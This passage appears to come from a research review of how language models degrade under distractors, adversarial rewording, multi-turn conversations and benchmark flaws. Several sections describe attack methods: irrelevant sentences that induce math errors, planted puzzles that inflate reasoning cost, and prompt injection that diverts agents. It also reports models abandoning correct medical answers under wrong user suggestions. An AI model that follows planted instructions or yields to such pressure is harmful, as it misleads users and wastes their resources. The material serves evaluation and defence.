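| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

On average, adding four random documents lowered scores by 2.5 points, and adding four similar ones lowered them by 4.2. Luo and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between similar and random documents only for GPT-5 mini, after combining the results for two and four added documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four similar documents than with four random ones.

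Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report far larger losses, of up to 80%, in *Lost in the Noise*. They added a random document, an unrelated chat, or a misleading text to questions from 11 benchmarks. A language model wrote the misleading texts to suit each question, so they are closer to deliberately adversarial input than to ordinary search results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with the random document, 20% with the chat and 38% with the misleading text.

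Some of these drops look larger because Lee and colleagues average the scores with the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply. The 80% drop is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With the arithmetic mean of the same 11 scores, its relative drop is 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with misleading text, the drop is 29% instead of 38%.

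Some current models seem to cope well when already long prompts get longer. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning about networks of connected items in prompts of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%. This drop was not statistically significant, but the test was evidently too small to rule out a real loss of that size. The type of surrounding text (essays, code or Wikipedia articles) made no clear difference. Because the shortest prompts were already 200,000 tokens long, the results don't show how much accuracy the models had lost by that length.

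Cutting text from a long prompt can remove distractors, but also information the model needs. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared indiscriminate cuts with cuts that spare the relevant text, using GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. On every benchmark, the two methods led to different and sometimes opposite conclusions about whether a shorter prompt helps.

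## Inputs chosen to cause wrong answers

Most distractors end up in a prompt by accident, but in an adversarial search, researchers deliberately look for text that makes a model fail. They start with a task the model can solve and make a change that shouldn't affect the correct answer, such as rewording the prompt or adding a sentence. They then run the model on the changed prompt, keep the changes that cause errors, and often use them to generate more. Finally, they test these changes on new tasks and other models to see whether the weakness is general or limited to one model on one question.

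A search can also find failures that its changes didn't cause. If a model answers the museum question correctly 98% of the time whatever text surrounds it, twenty attempts have a 33% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. To rule this out, researchers need to rerun both the original prompt and the changed one. They also need to check that the change hasn't altered the correct answer.

### Changing the instruction

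Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large tests of this kind, *PromptRobust*, originally called PromptBench. They changed only the instruction, such as a request to label film reviews as positive or negative, and left the reviews alone. One harmful wording could therefore worsen the results for a whole dataset.

The researchers changed the instructions at four levels. Character-level changes added, removed or swapped letters, as a typo would. Word-level changes replaced words with synonyms or other words that fit the context. Sentence-level changes added a pointless phrase or a random string to the end of the instruction. At the meaning level, they wrote instructions in six other languages and translated them into English, which produced slightly unusual phrasing.

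The performance drop rate measures the damage:

performance drop rate = 1 − (total score with the changed instruction / total score with the original)

This is the same as the relative drop, so a fall from 90 correct labels to 63 gives a rate of 0.30. A negative rate means the change improved performance.

Word-level changes did the most harm, with average drops of 31% and 33% for the two methods tested. The average drop was 22% for translated instructions, 17% to 21% for typos, and 11% to 12% for added phrases and strings. The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level changes, which doesn't match its table.

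Differences between models were much larger. The average drop was 8% for GPT-4, 18% for ChatGPT, 51% for Llama 2 13B and 69% for Vicuna 13B. Vicuna's drop on film reviews was 83%, which would reduce even a perfect score to 17%. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so Vicuna probably often replied with something that wasn't a label.

Zhu and colleagues attacked the three instructions of each type that had performed best out of ten. An instruction that comes top partly by luck will tend to do worse after any change, so the measured drops are probably somewhat too large. GPT-4's 8% drop, however, may be far too small, because searching against GPT-4 cost too much and the researchers instead reused the instructions that had harmed ChatGPT. Such instructions transferred poorly between models. When the search had used ChatGPT, the most harmful word-level method lowered two other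 models' scores by only 5% and 8%.

### Which part of the instruction matters most

In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) divided prompts into five parts: the role given to the model, the directive that states the task, additional information, the output format, and examples. They then changed one part at a time by inserting stray symbols, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, rewriting sentences, or removing the whole part.

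The attack success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given anyway, so it needs comparing with the control group, in which no meaningful part was changed. The table averages the published results for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on medical questions, translation, password checking and code. It leaves out the cases where a whole part was missing.

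| Part changed | Failure rate | Difference from control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 60.3% | +5.8 |
| Additional information | 55.3% | +0.8 |
| None (control) | 54.5% | – |
| Output format | 53.5% | −1.0 |
| Examples | 53.5% | −1.0 |
| Role | 52.3% | −2.3 |

Only changes to the directive, the part of the prompt that states the task, substantially raised the failure rate. Removing the directive raised it to 85%, but the task can't be done without that information.

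Zheng and colleagues also conclude that changes to meaning do more harm than stray symbols, but their results for the directive don't show this. The failure rate was 60.4% with symbols, 59.7% with synonyms and 59.9% with rewritten sentences.

### Irrelevant sentences in math problems

The best-known search of this kind is CatAttack, which looks for irrelevant sentences that make a model fail at math. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched on DeepSeek V3 because running thousands of attempts on a reasoning model would have been slow and expensive. They then tried the sentences they found on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

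The study began with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong. For each of the other 1,618, a second model proposed up to twenty additions, and a third model checked V3's answers. The search found a failure for 574 problems, or 35%. If V3 made random errors 2% of the time, chance alone would produce about 33%, so the first stage provides little evidence about whether the additions did any harm.

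Of those 574 changed problems, 114 also led R1 to a wrong answer. When the researchers checked by hand, only about 60% of the changed problems still had their original meaning, and R1 had made an error on about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 genuine failures. An automatic search meant to confuse the model can often change the meaning of the question instead.

The researchers then chose three additions that did not refer to any particular problem: advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong number as the answer. They tested these on 225 new problems with repeated runs. In the first version of the paper, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's output rose to 8.0%, 2.83 times its usual rate.

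These figures are weak evidence of harm because they count a problem as failed if any of the three additions produced an error. If R1 makes an error on 1.5% of single runs, three harmless additions would produce at least one error 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%. The reported rates are almost exactly what three attempts would produce if the additions had no effect.

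The results for single additions are more informative. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate, the financial advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the fact about cats left it unchanged. For the smaller model, the suggested number and the fact about cats each multiplied the error rate by 1.24, and the financial advice multiplied it by 1.94. According to the paper's abstract, the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of an error, but these figures don't support that. The effects of the suggested number and the financial advice may be real, although 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four.

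A suggested answer can mislead a model. R1 correctly found a length of 61 in a geometry problem, using 2,346 tokens. When the prompt ended by asking if the answer might be about 175, R1 produced 16,420 tokens. It listed the right pair of factors, 33 and 61, but added them instead of choosing one. When the result led to a contradiction, it gave 175 because the prompt had suggested it.

Responses often became longer even when the answer stayed correct. With text added to the problem, 28% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the original problem. The rate was 26% for o1 and 17% for o3-mini. However, length also varies between ordinary runs, and there are no comparable rates for rerunning the original problem.

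### Newer searches and newer models

*FlipJev* (2026), a more recent search, has a better control. It looked for one short text per dataset that would change a model's decisions about documents. On documents not used in the search, these texts changed 114 of 264 decisions (43%), while a neutral note changed none. The model was therefore reacting to what the texts said, not just to the presence of an added note.

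Whether text optimized to attack one model also works on others depends heavily on how similar the models are. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes text optimized to make the small model Qwen3-4B follow planted instructions. It worked roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

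Some readable prompts may transfer between models because they have no clearly correct response. *AdversaBench* (2026) took 15 prompts that had made Llama 3.1 8B fail and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B. Those with ambiguous or conflicting requirements transferred best. The study's three judges always agreed about failures of reasoning but often disagreed about failures to follow instructions.

Other recent tests apply a fixed set of changes, so they come closer to measuring ordinary variation. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranges competition math problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two smaller open models lost 47% and 53%. Because the other two strong models lost far less, Claude's drop could come from how it formats its answers, which would be worth ruling out before attributing the drop to its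 reasoning.

GPT-5.4 did much worse with simulated typing errors, so a model that is robust to one kind of change can evidently be fragile under another. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), its thinking mode lost 23 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, and 19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The standard mode lost only 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

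*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) combines several kinds of change into one measure. Its families of changes include rephrasing, new names, distractors and typos. If a₀ is a model's accuracy on the original problem and a_f is its accuracy under family f, then

largest drop = max over f of (a₀ − a_f)

If the model always solves a problem in its original form, the problem counts as robust when the largest drop is at most 10 points and as spurious when it is 25 points or more. Spurious means that the model's success was fragile. One of the seven families adds a contradiction, so the correct response is to say that no solution exists.

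Taking the largest drop also makes it easier for random errors to trigger the label, so the label is reliable only with enough runs. Suppose a model solves a problem 95% of the time under all seven families. With four runs per family, one error is enough for a 25-point drop, and the probability that at least one family contains an error is 76%. With ten runs per family, a drop of at least 25 points takes three errors in the same family, and the probability falls to about 8%.

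### Wrong suggestions in clinical questions

A user who is honestly mistaken can also suggest a wrong answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. They scripted the wrong suggestions from each question's answer options rather than searching for the most harmful ones.

The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. In each later turn, the user offers another wrong option and asks whether the model will keep its answer or switch. The score, like the all-instructions rate, counts only conversations in which every choice is correct.

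The table shows accuracy in percent, first when the same question is asked once with all the options listed, and then for the conversation. MedQA and MedMCQA contain exam questions, and the JAMA cases describe real patients.

| Model | MedQA | JAMA cases | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 → 89.8 | 78.5 → 76.2 | 84.0 → 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 → 80.0 | 69.2 → 52.5 | 81.0 → 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.4 → 70.8 | 61.3 → 60.2 | 68.8 → 63.6 |
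| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 → 56.3 | 67.2 → 37.8 | 73.8 → 56.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.2 → 5.9 | 60.7 → 12.8 | 70.3 → 13.4 |
| Average of all 17 models | 57.4 → 41.0 | 52.5 → 38.9 | 59.3 → 42.0 |

GPT-5.2's drops were so small that, with 400 questions per dataset, chance could explain each of them. At the other extreme, Qwen3 32B's results look suspiciously close to random choice. The JAMA and MedMCQA questions have four options, so each conversation involves three decisions. Making all three by coin toss would keep the correct answer 12.5% of the time, and Qwen3 32B scored 12.8% and 13.4%. The 8B and 14B versions scored almost exactly the same.

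These three models may have been answering at random, perhaps because of a technical fault, and they account for much of the loss. Without them, the average loss shrinks from 16.4 to 7.6 points on MedQA, from 13.5 to 6.9 on the JAMA cases, and from 17.3 to 9.8 on MedMCQA. Several other models were still affected, especially GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. All the models had to answer without working through the case first, which may have made them easier to sway.

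In a second test, the researchers removed the correct answer, so the model had to choose "None of the Above" and keep rejecting wrong suggestions. GPT-5.2 did this throughout the conversation on 69.5% of MedQA questions but only 49.0% of JAMA cases. These final rates are informative. The paper also reports an average loss of about 33 points on these two datasets, but the reported losses aren't informative because the baseline column repeats the accuracy scores from the first test.

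A model's willingness to switch answers is useful if the new suggestion is right. After correctly rejecting one wrong option on a JAMA case, GPT-5.2 accepted a correct suggestion 93% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 94% of the correct suggestions but also 53% of the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues say that most models tend towards "blind switching", where they accept right and wrong suggestions equally often. Among the larger models, this is true only of the three suspicious Qwen3 models. GPT-4o accepted too many wrong suggestions, but it still accepted correct ones more often.

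Wrong intermediate steps can mislead models too. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that inserting a scripted calculation error into a model's working reduced accuracy by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. Two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, lost more than half their accuracy. GPT-4o mini used the wrong value in later steps without flagging it.

### Correct answers at a higher cost

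Some adversarial text is designed to waste computation without changing the answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put an unrelated puzzle into material that a model reads to answer a question, such as a web page. The model works on the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then gives the user an ordinary answer. Whoever pays for the tokens is charged for the extra reasoning, and the user may notice only a delay.

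The table shows results for five of the nine models. SQuAD has simple factual questions, and the murder mysteries require reasoning about a long story.

| Model | SQuAD: reasoning tokens | SQuAD: accuracy | Mysteries: reasoning tokens | Mysteries: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% | 1,300 → 7,710 | 74% → 72% |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% | 1,030 → 5,770 | 80% → 74% |
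| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 | 97% → 97% | 1,180 → 5,680 | 58% → 66% |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% | 670 → 1,810 | 80% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 → 4,450 | 100% → 100% | 380 → 710 | 58% → 52% |

The largest increase was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD. Such ratios are large partly because easy questions need little reasoning to begin with. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, the cost of reasoning for one SQuAD question rises from about 0.15 cents to 2.9 cents, which could be a large added expense for a service that answers millions of questions.

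The attack lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across all nine models and five sets of questions, so Kumar and colleagues are nearly right to say that it preserves accuracy. On the murder mysteries, accuracy fell for eight of the nine models, and the average drop across all nine was 5.6 points. With only 50 mysteries, any single model's result is weak evidence on its own, but a drop in eight of nine models suggests that the puzzle sometimes interferes with harder reasoning.

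Coding agents also reasoned more when the puzzle was in a file they read. The amount of reasoning roughly quadrupled in Codex running GPT-5.4, rose by 10 to 13 times in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, and rose by 1.1 to 2.8 times in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. All three agents still passed every test of the finished program.

Newer models don't seem to be more resistant. On one set of factual questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 reasoning tokens, but adding the puzzle raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Without knowing Fable 5's normal usage, we can't tell whether it is more vulnerable or just reasons at greater length in general.

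### Losing the user's task to planted instructions

Prompt injection places instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's request. Most studies focus on whether the model follows those instructions, but whether it still completes the user's task matters more for answer quality.

*CausalArmor* (2026) uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and measures three things separately. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, utility under attack is the share it completes when there is one, and the attack success rate is how often the planted instructions work.

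The attack success rate doesn't measure how much task success falls under attack. Suppose an agent normally completes 80 of 100 tasks. Under attack, it obeys the planted instructions 20 times, but in most of those runs it also finishes the user's task, and it completes 75 tasks overall. The attack success rate is 20%, but task success has fallen by only 5 percentage points. Task success can also fall a lot when the attack success rate is low, because planted instructions can distract an agent that doesn't obey them.

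*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports that severe attacks lowered success on the user's tasks by 10% to 30%, both for an undefended agent and for agents with several common defences. The attacks succeeded against the undefended agent more than 20% of the time.

The loss is less consistent in longer tasks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 40 realistic jobs on a computer, such as fixing errors and setting up software, and ran them with and without planted instructions. Without added defences, the attack success rate ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across 19 models. No model refused outright in more than 1% of its runs, so refusals can't explain much lost work. Some models completed more of the users' tasks with the planted instructions than without them.

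Such gains may be noise. The baseline comes from only 720 runs without an attack, one for each of the 40 tasks on each of the 18 models. If a model completes about half the tasks, its baseline score has a standard error of up to 8 points. The scores under attack are much more precise because they come from about 26,000 undefended runs. Repeating the tasks without attacks would be the simplest way to find out how much attacks reduce the number of tasks these agents complete.

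## How far the benchmarks can be trusted

In most tests of split conversations, one language model plays the user, another answers, and a program or a third model grades the result. The simulated user and the automated grader can each affect the scores, as can the wording of the prompts, the number of runs and how researchers choose the tasks.

### Simulated and real users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared user simulators with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' flight bookings and retail orders. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with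 people.

The transcripts suggest why. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and mentioned that it didn't have the order number. Its conversation took three turns, and the participant's took eight. Overall, 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

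However, the participants were acting out someone else's problem, and real customers probably make different mistakes from people following a script. One of the researchers checked 51 of the human conversations by hand and rejected 11 for poor role-play or careless survey answers. An automatic filter removed most such cases from the final data, but the 63.6% only approximates what real customers would get.

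Telling a simulator to act more like a person can make it less like one overall. On 50 of the tasks, a prompt that asked GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The prompt reduced the model's excessive politeness, but the model expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a simulator, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations. On 65 math and Python tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. In the original split conversations, GPT-4o averaged about 65% on the same two kinds of task, roughly halfway between those two scores.

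The simulator may have caused some of that 17-point gap. UserLM-8b often added demands that weren't part of the task, such as a new name for the function, which could make a correct program fail its tests. The simulators also conveyed only 76% to 86% of the original information, so an assistant may have failed because it never received a requirement.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems. A simulated conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying the task description, and evaded at least one of three detectors of artificial text. The paper's new simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

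Real conversations passed only 80.2% of the time, so the test is imperfect. It also slightly overstates how human UserLM-2.0 seems, because fooling one detector is enough to pass. A detector trained on UserLM-2.0's messages gave them, on average, only a 9% probability of being human. Still, the older simulators' low scores are a good reason to distrust small differences between assistants tested with them.

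### Whether split tests overstate the loss

Laban and colleagues argue that their tests probably understate how often models get lost in real conversations, because their simulated user always states the goal first, eventually reveals every requirement, and never gives up or misunderstands a term. Zhou and colleagues' results support this, because a cooperative simulator usually raised the agent's score. If the same is true of split conversations, the drop in performance from a single clear prompt would be larger with real users. Errors by the simulator and the grading models explain little of the drop. Laban and colleagues reviewed several hundred conversations and found errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

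One reason to think the benchmarks overstate how much fragmented prompts degrade answers is that each message reveals so little. Gul and colleagues found that real users revealed 56% of their task in the first message, while a typical split request has three to five pieces, so its first message contains only a fifth to a third. The 56% may even be too low, because it leaves out people who said everything in one message and counts later requests that users may have thought of only after seeing a reply. Real users also repeated 39% of the parts of their task, which could help a model that had overlooked something. Laban and colleagues themselves call their small pieces "unrealistic and potentially adversarial" and describe the experiment as a stress test.

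The 39% average loss is therefore probably too high for an ordinary chat with several messages, which fits the small losses that Tack and colleagues found when the first message was fairly complete. If a user starts with a vague goal and adds the requirements one by one, 39% could easily be too low for the older models it describes. To find out, researchers would need to have people complete the same tasks with one message and with several. Zhou and colleagues had no single-message condition, so their study measures how simulators change the score but not the size of the loss.

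### Credit for the best answer

Scoring a split conversation by its best answer can reward lucky guesses. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also benefit from lenient grading or its memory of a public benchmark. For example, a model that has memorized a standard Python exercise could write the right function after only the first message.

This is hard to correct for afterwards because the conversation stops as soon as an answer is right. The transcripts therefore don't show whether the model would have abandoned that answer after receiving the remaining requirements. To find out, someone would have to continue the conversations.

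On tasks with partial credit, taking the best score also rewards random variation. If a model writes four equally good summaries whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will average about 10 points above the mean. The real advantage is smaller because the early summaries cover fewer documents.

### Errors by model judges

A program can count words or run code, but many tasks need a judge that can read the answer. To see how reliable a model judge is, Harada and colleagues scored ManyIFEval with both a program and GPT-4o. The table shows the all-instructions rate.

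| Instructions | Program | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The program found a drop of 36 points between five and ten instructions, and the judge found a drop of only 16. A simple model explains the difference. If p is the true success rate, a is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and b is the share of bad responses that it passes, then

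measured success rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

When a and b stay the same in both conditions,

measured loss = (a − b) × true loss

If GPT-4o passed every good response, it must have passed 57% of the bad ones with five instructions and 56% with ten. Its error rate on bad responses may therefore have stayed about the same as the number of instructions grew. Because there were more bad responses with ten instructions, a constant error rate would have let more of them pass, hiding more than half of the decline.

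A judge can do much better with a narrower question. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, a benchmark of long conversations, gives the judge a yes-or-no question written for each task, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts. With these questions, the judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time. When they received the whole conversation and had to work out the criteria for success, agreement was 36%. Random pass-or-fail decisions would produce 50% agreement, which suggests that the judges repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, perhaps by passing responses that overlooked an earlier detail.

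Automatic scoring can also be unreliable when a task has several acceptable outcomes. τ-bench uses a program to check whether the agent left the database in exactly the expected state. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the program passed, although some of these were probably requests that the agent had correctly refused. Customers can't see the database, so they may be wrong about what the agent did, but this much disagreement means the program's score is a poor measure of their satisfaction.

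### Reworded instructions and repeated runs

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models with high benchmark scores follow instructions after small changes to the prompt. They started with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, and added nine variants of each. One original prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Three of its variants reword the request, three add a harmless extra requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, and three change the requirement or the task, for instance by changing the length to "around 450 words".

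Reliable@10 is worst-case accuracy over the ten versions. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on this measure, a relative drop of 18.3%. The small model Qwen3 0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%, the largest among the 46 models.

These drops don't mean that GPT-5 did 18.3% worse on the average variant. If it had made errors independently at its original rate, it would have scored only 66%, so its errors cluster on certain tasks, as they did in the tests by Kelly and colleagues. The variants also differ in difficulty, since "around 450 words" leaves much less room for error than "at least 400". Counting only the original and the three rewordings, GPT-5 passed all four versions 90.4% of the time.

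Worst-case scoring also magnifies mistakes in the benchmark. If 1% of the generated variants were impossible to satisfy, up to 9% of the tasks could contain at least one, and a perfect model could score as low as 91%. Dong and colleagues used an automatic checker to remove faulty prompts, and it caught nearly all the errors they had planted to test it.

The researchers also ran each original prompt ten times on four open models, which shows how often a model fails on an unchanged prompt.

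| Model | Original prompt, one run | Same prompt, all ten runs correct | Ten versions, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Rerunning the same prompt produced about a third of the total drop for Llama and more than half for the other three models. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs used a temperature of 1, while in the main test the models always chose the most likely token. Running every version several times at the same temperature would much better separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs.

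Clustered errors also make a benchmark less precise than its size suggests. With m versions of each task and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the factor for ten versions is 5.5, so 5,410 prompts are as informative as about 980 independent ones. Treating every prompt as independent would make the margin of error far too narrow.

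Sampling error also affects rankings. Dong and colleagues point out that Gemma 3 27B ranks 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on reliable@10. The models ranked 2nd to 8th on reliable@10 all score between 61.2% and 63.4%. With 541 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so much of Gemma's difference in rank could be due to chance.

### Progress on MultiChallenge

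MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first message, remembers details about the user, edits a document through several versions, and stays consistent with its earlier replies. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, March 2026) reports scores obtained using a new judge and a dataset with 54 revised tasks. Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.7%, followed by two versions of GPT-5 at about 63%. The update raises the possibility that 66% might be a "soft ceiling" for current methods.

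Scale Labs' latest leaderboard lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 82.0%, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7% and Muse Spark at 75.5%. Their margins of error, 4 to 5 points, overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain, but scores have clearly improved since March. The table compares these results with earlier ones from the revised benchmark.

| Developer | Scores, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 39.4%, GPT-5 (thinking) 63.2%, GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0% |
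| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 36.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 65.7%, Gemini 4 Argon 78.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) 51.6%, Claude Opus 4 (thinking) 58.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) 59.0% |

The models differ in size and reasoning settings as well as age, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. Some scores also look wrong. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without thinking and 37.2% with maximum thinking, which could well be due to a technical fault.

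A single overall score can hide a weakness in one skill. In March, editing earlier versions of a document was the hardest of the four skills. Models averaged about 38.5% on it and the best scored 57.5%, while the best score for remembering details about the user was 82.0%.

Scale Labs kept a conversation in MultiChallenge only if at least three of six models from 2024 failed it. Those six models would therefore score higher on a fresh sample of similar conversations, and some of the apparent progress since then comes from this selection. MultiChallenge also has no version that gives the same tasks in a single prompt, so a rising score shows that models are getting better at these conversations, but not that they lose less accuracy when a task takes several turns.

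### A history written by another model

Some benchmarks save money by giving every model the same earlier conversation, with replies that another model wrote. Chat services can create the same situation when they switch models mid-conversation, for example because of an upgrade or an outage. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how this affects the final answer.

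They used nine models and tested every ordered pair. The first model wrote all the replies except the last, and the second wrote the last one. The effect of a switch from model A to model B is

effect = (B's score after A's replies) − (B's score after its own replies)

In 200 conversations from Multi-IF, each of three messages adds requirements, and the final reply has to satisfy them all. GPT-5 nano's success rate rose by 13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by nearly 8 points when GPT-5 nano had written them. In another 200 conversations with questions about a passage, the effects ranged from about −4 to +4 points, even though the passage stayed in the context.

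On Multi-IF, 18 of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect, and only two of those were losses. Chance alone would produce about four significant results. However, the 18 aren't independent. GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the final reply in 13 of them, and all comparisons for a given final model use the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, every switch to that model would look beneficial. GPT-5 nano's average gain of 10 points is probably too large for a low baseline to explain fully, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average gain of under 7 points is less certain.

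Giving every model the same conversation history makes their scores easier to compare, but it can help a weak model by showing it good earlier replies. It can also hide mistakes that a model would have made earlier and carried forward. The scores therefore don't necessarily predict how a model will do in conversations where it writes every reply itself.

### What a sound test should report

- The score on a matched single prompt, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule.
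- For conversations, the score of the final answer as well as the best one.
- How much of the task the simulated user conveyed, and whether a smaller test with people gives the same ranking of models.
- How often the judge passes bad answers and fails good ones, checked by hand in each condition.
- The number of versions and runs, with average and worst-case accuracy and margins of error that treat each task as one unit.
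- How the researchers chose the tasks, which model wrote the earlier replies, and the exact model versions and reasoning settings.

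## Defences that rewrite the prompt or the history

Many defences leave the model alone and change only the text it reads. They can repeat the user's requirements, shorten the history, reorganize a list of instructions or cut out distracting sentences. The recovery rate measures how much of the original loss a defence restores:

recovery rate = (score with the defence − degraded score) / (original score − degraded score)

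If a model falls from 90% to 60% and a defence brings it back to 75%, the recovery rate is 50%.

### Repeating the requirements

Laban and colleagues tried two changes to split conversations besides the final recap, in which the user restates every requirement and calls the earlier answers wrong. They tested these two changes on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. In the first, cumulative repetition, each new message also repeats all the previous ones. For the second, they added a sentence to the system prompt to tell the model that the user may not give all the information at once and that it can ask for clarification.

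| Condition | GPT-4o | Recovery rate | GPT-4o-mini | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified prompt | 93.0 | – | 86.8 | – |
| Listed prompt | 90.9 | – | 84.4 | – |
| Split conversation | 59.1 | – | 50.4 | – |
| Split, with warning | 60.2 | 3% | not tested | – |
| Split, with cumulative repetition | 65.3 | 18% | 61.8 | 31% |
| Split, with final recap | 76.6 | 52% | 66.5 | 44% |

The paper puts the recovery from repetition at 15–20%, which fits GPT-4o but is too low for GPT-4o-mini.

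The recap's lead over repetition is partly artificial. The recap gives the model an extra attempt, which can't lower the score because only the best answer counts. With repetition, the last message also contains every requirement, but the model gets no extra attempt and no indication that it has been wrong. A real chat program also can't predict which message will be the last, so it can't time a recap.

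Repetition is possible in practice but makes the conversation longer. With five requirements of equal length, the user's messages contain fifteen pieces instead of five. It also suits only conversations about a single request. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MT-OSC* that when a chat contains several separate requests, the model often answers the old ones again.

The warning adds almost no overhead and raised scores by 1.1 points on average. Some individual changes were much larger, though part of them may be chance: GPT-4o's score rose by 6.7 points on Python code and fell by 6.0 on tool calls. The test may also underestimate the warning's benefit, because the simulated user reveals at most one requirement per message. A model that asks three good questions still has to wait three turns for the answers.

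### Starting a new chat

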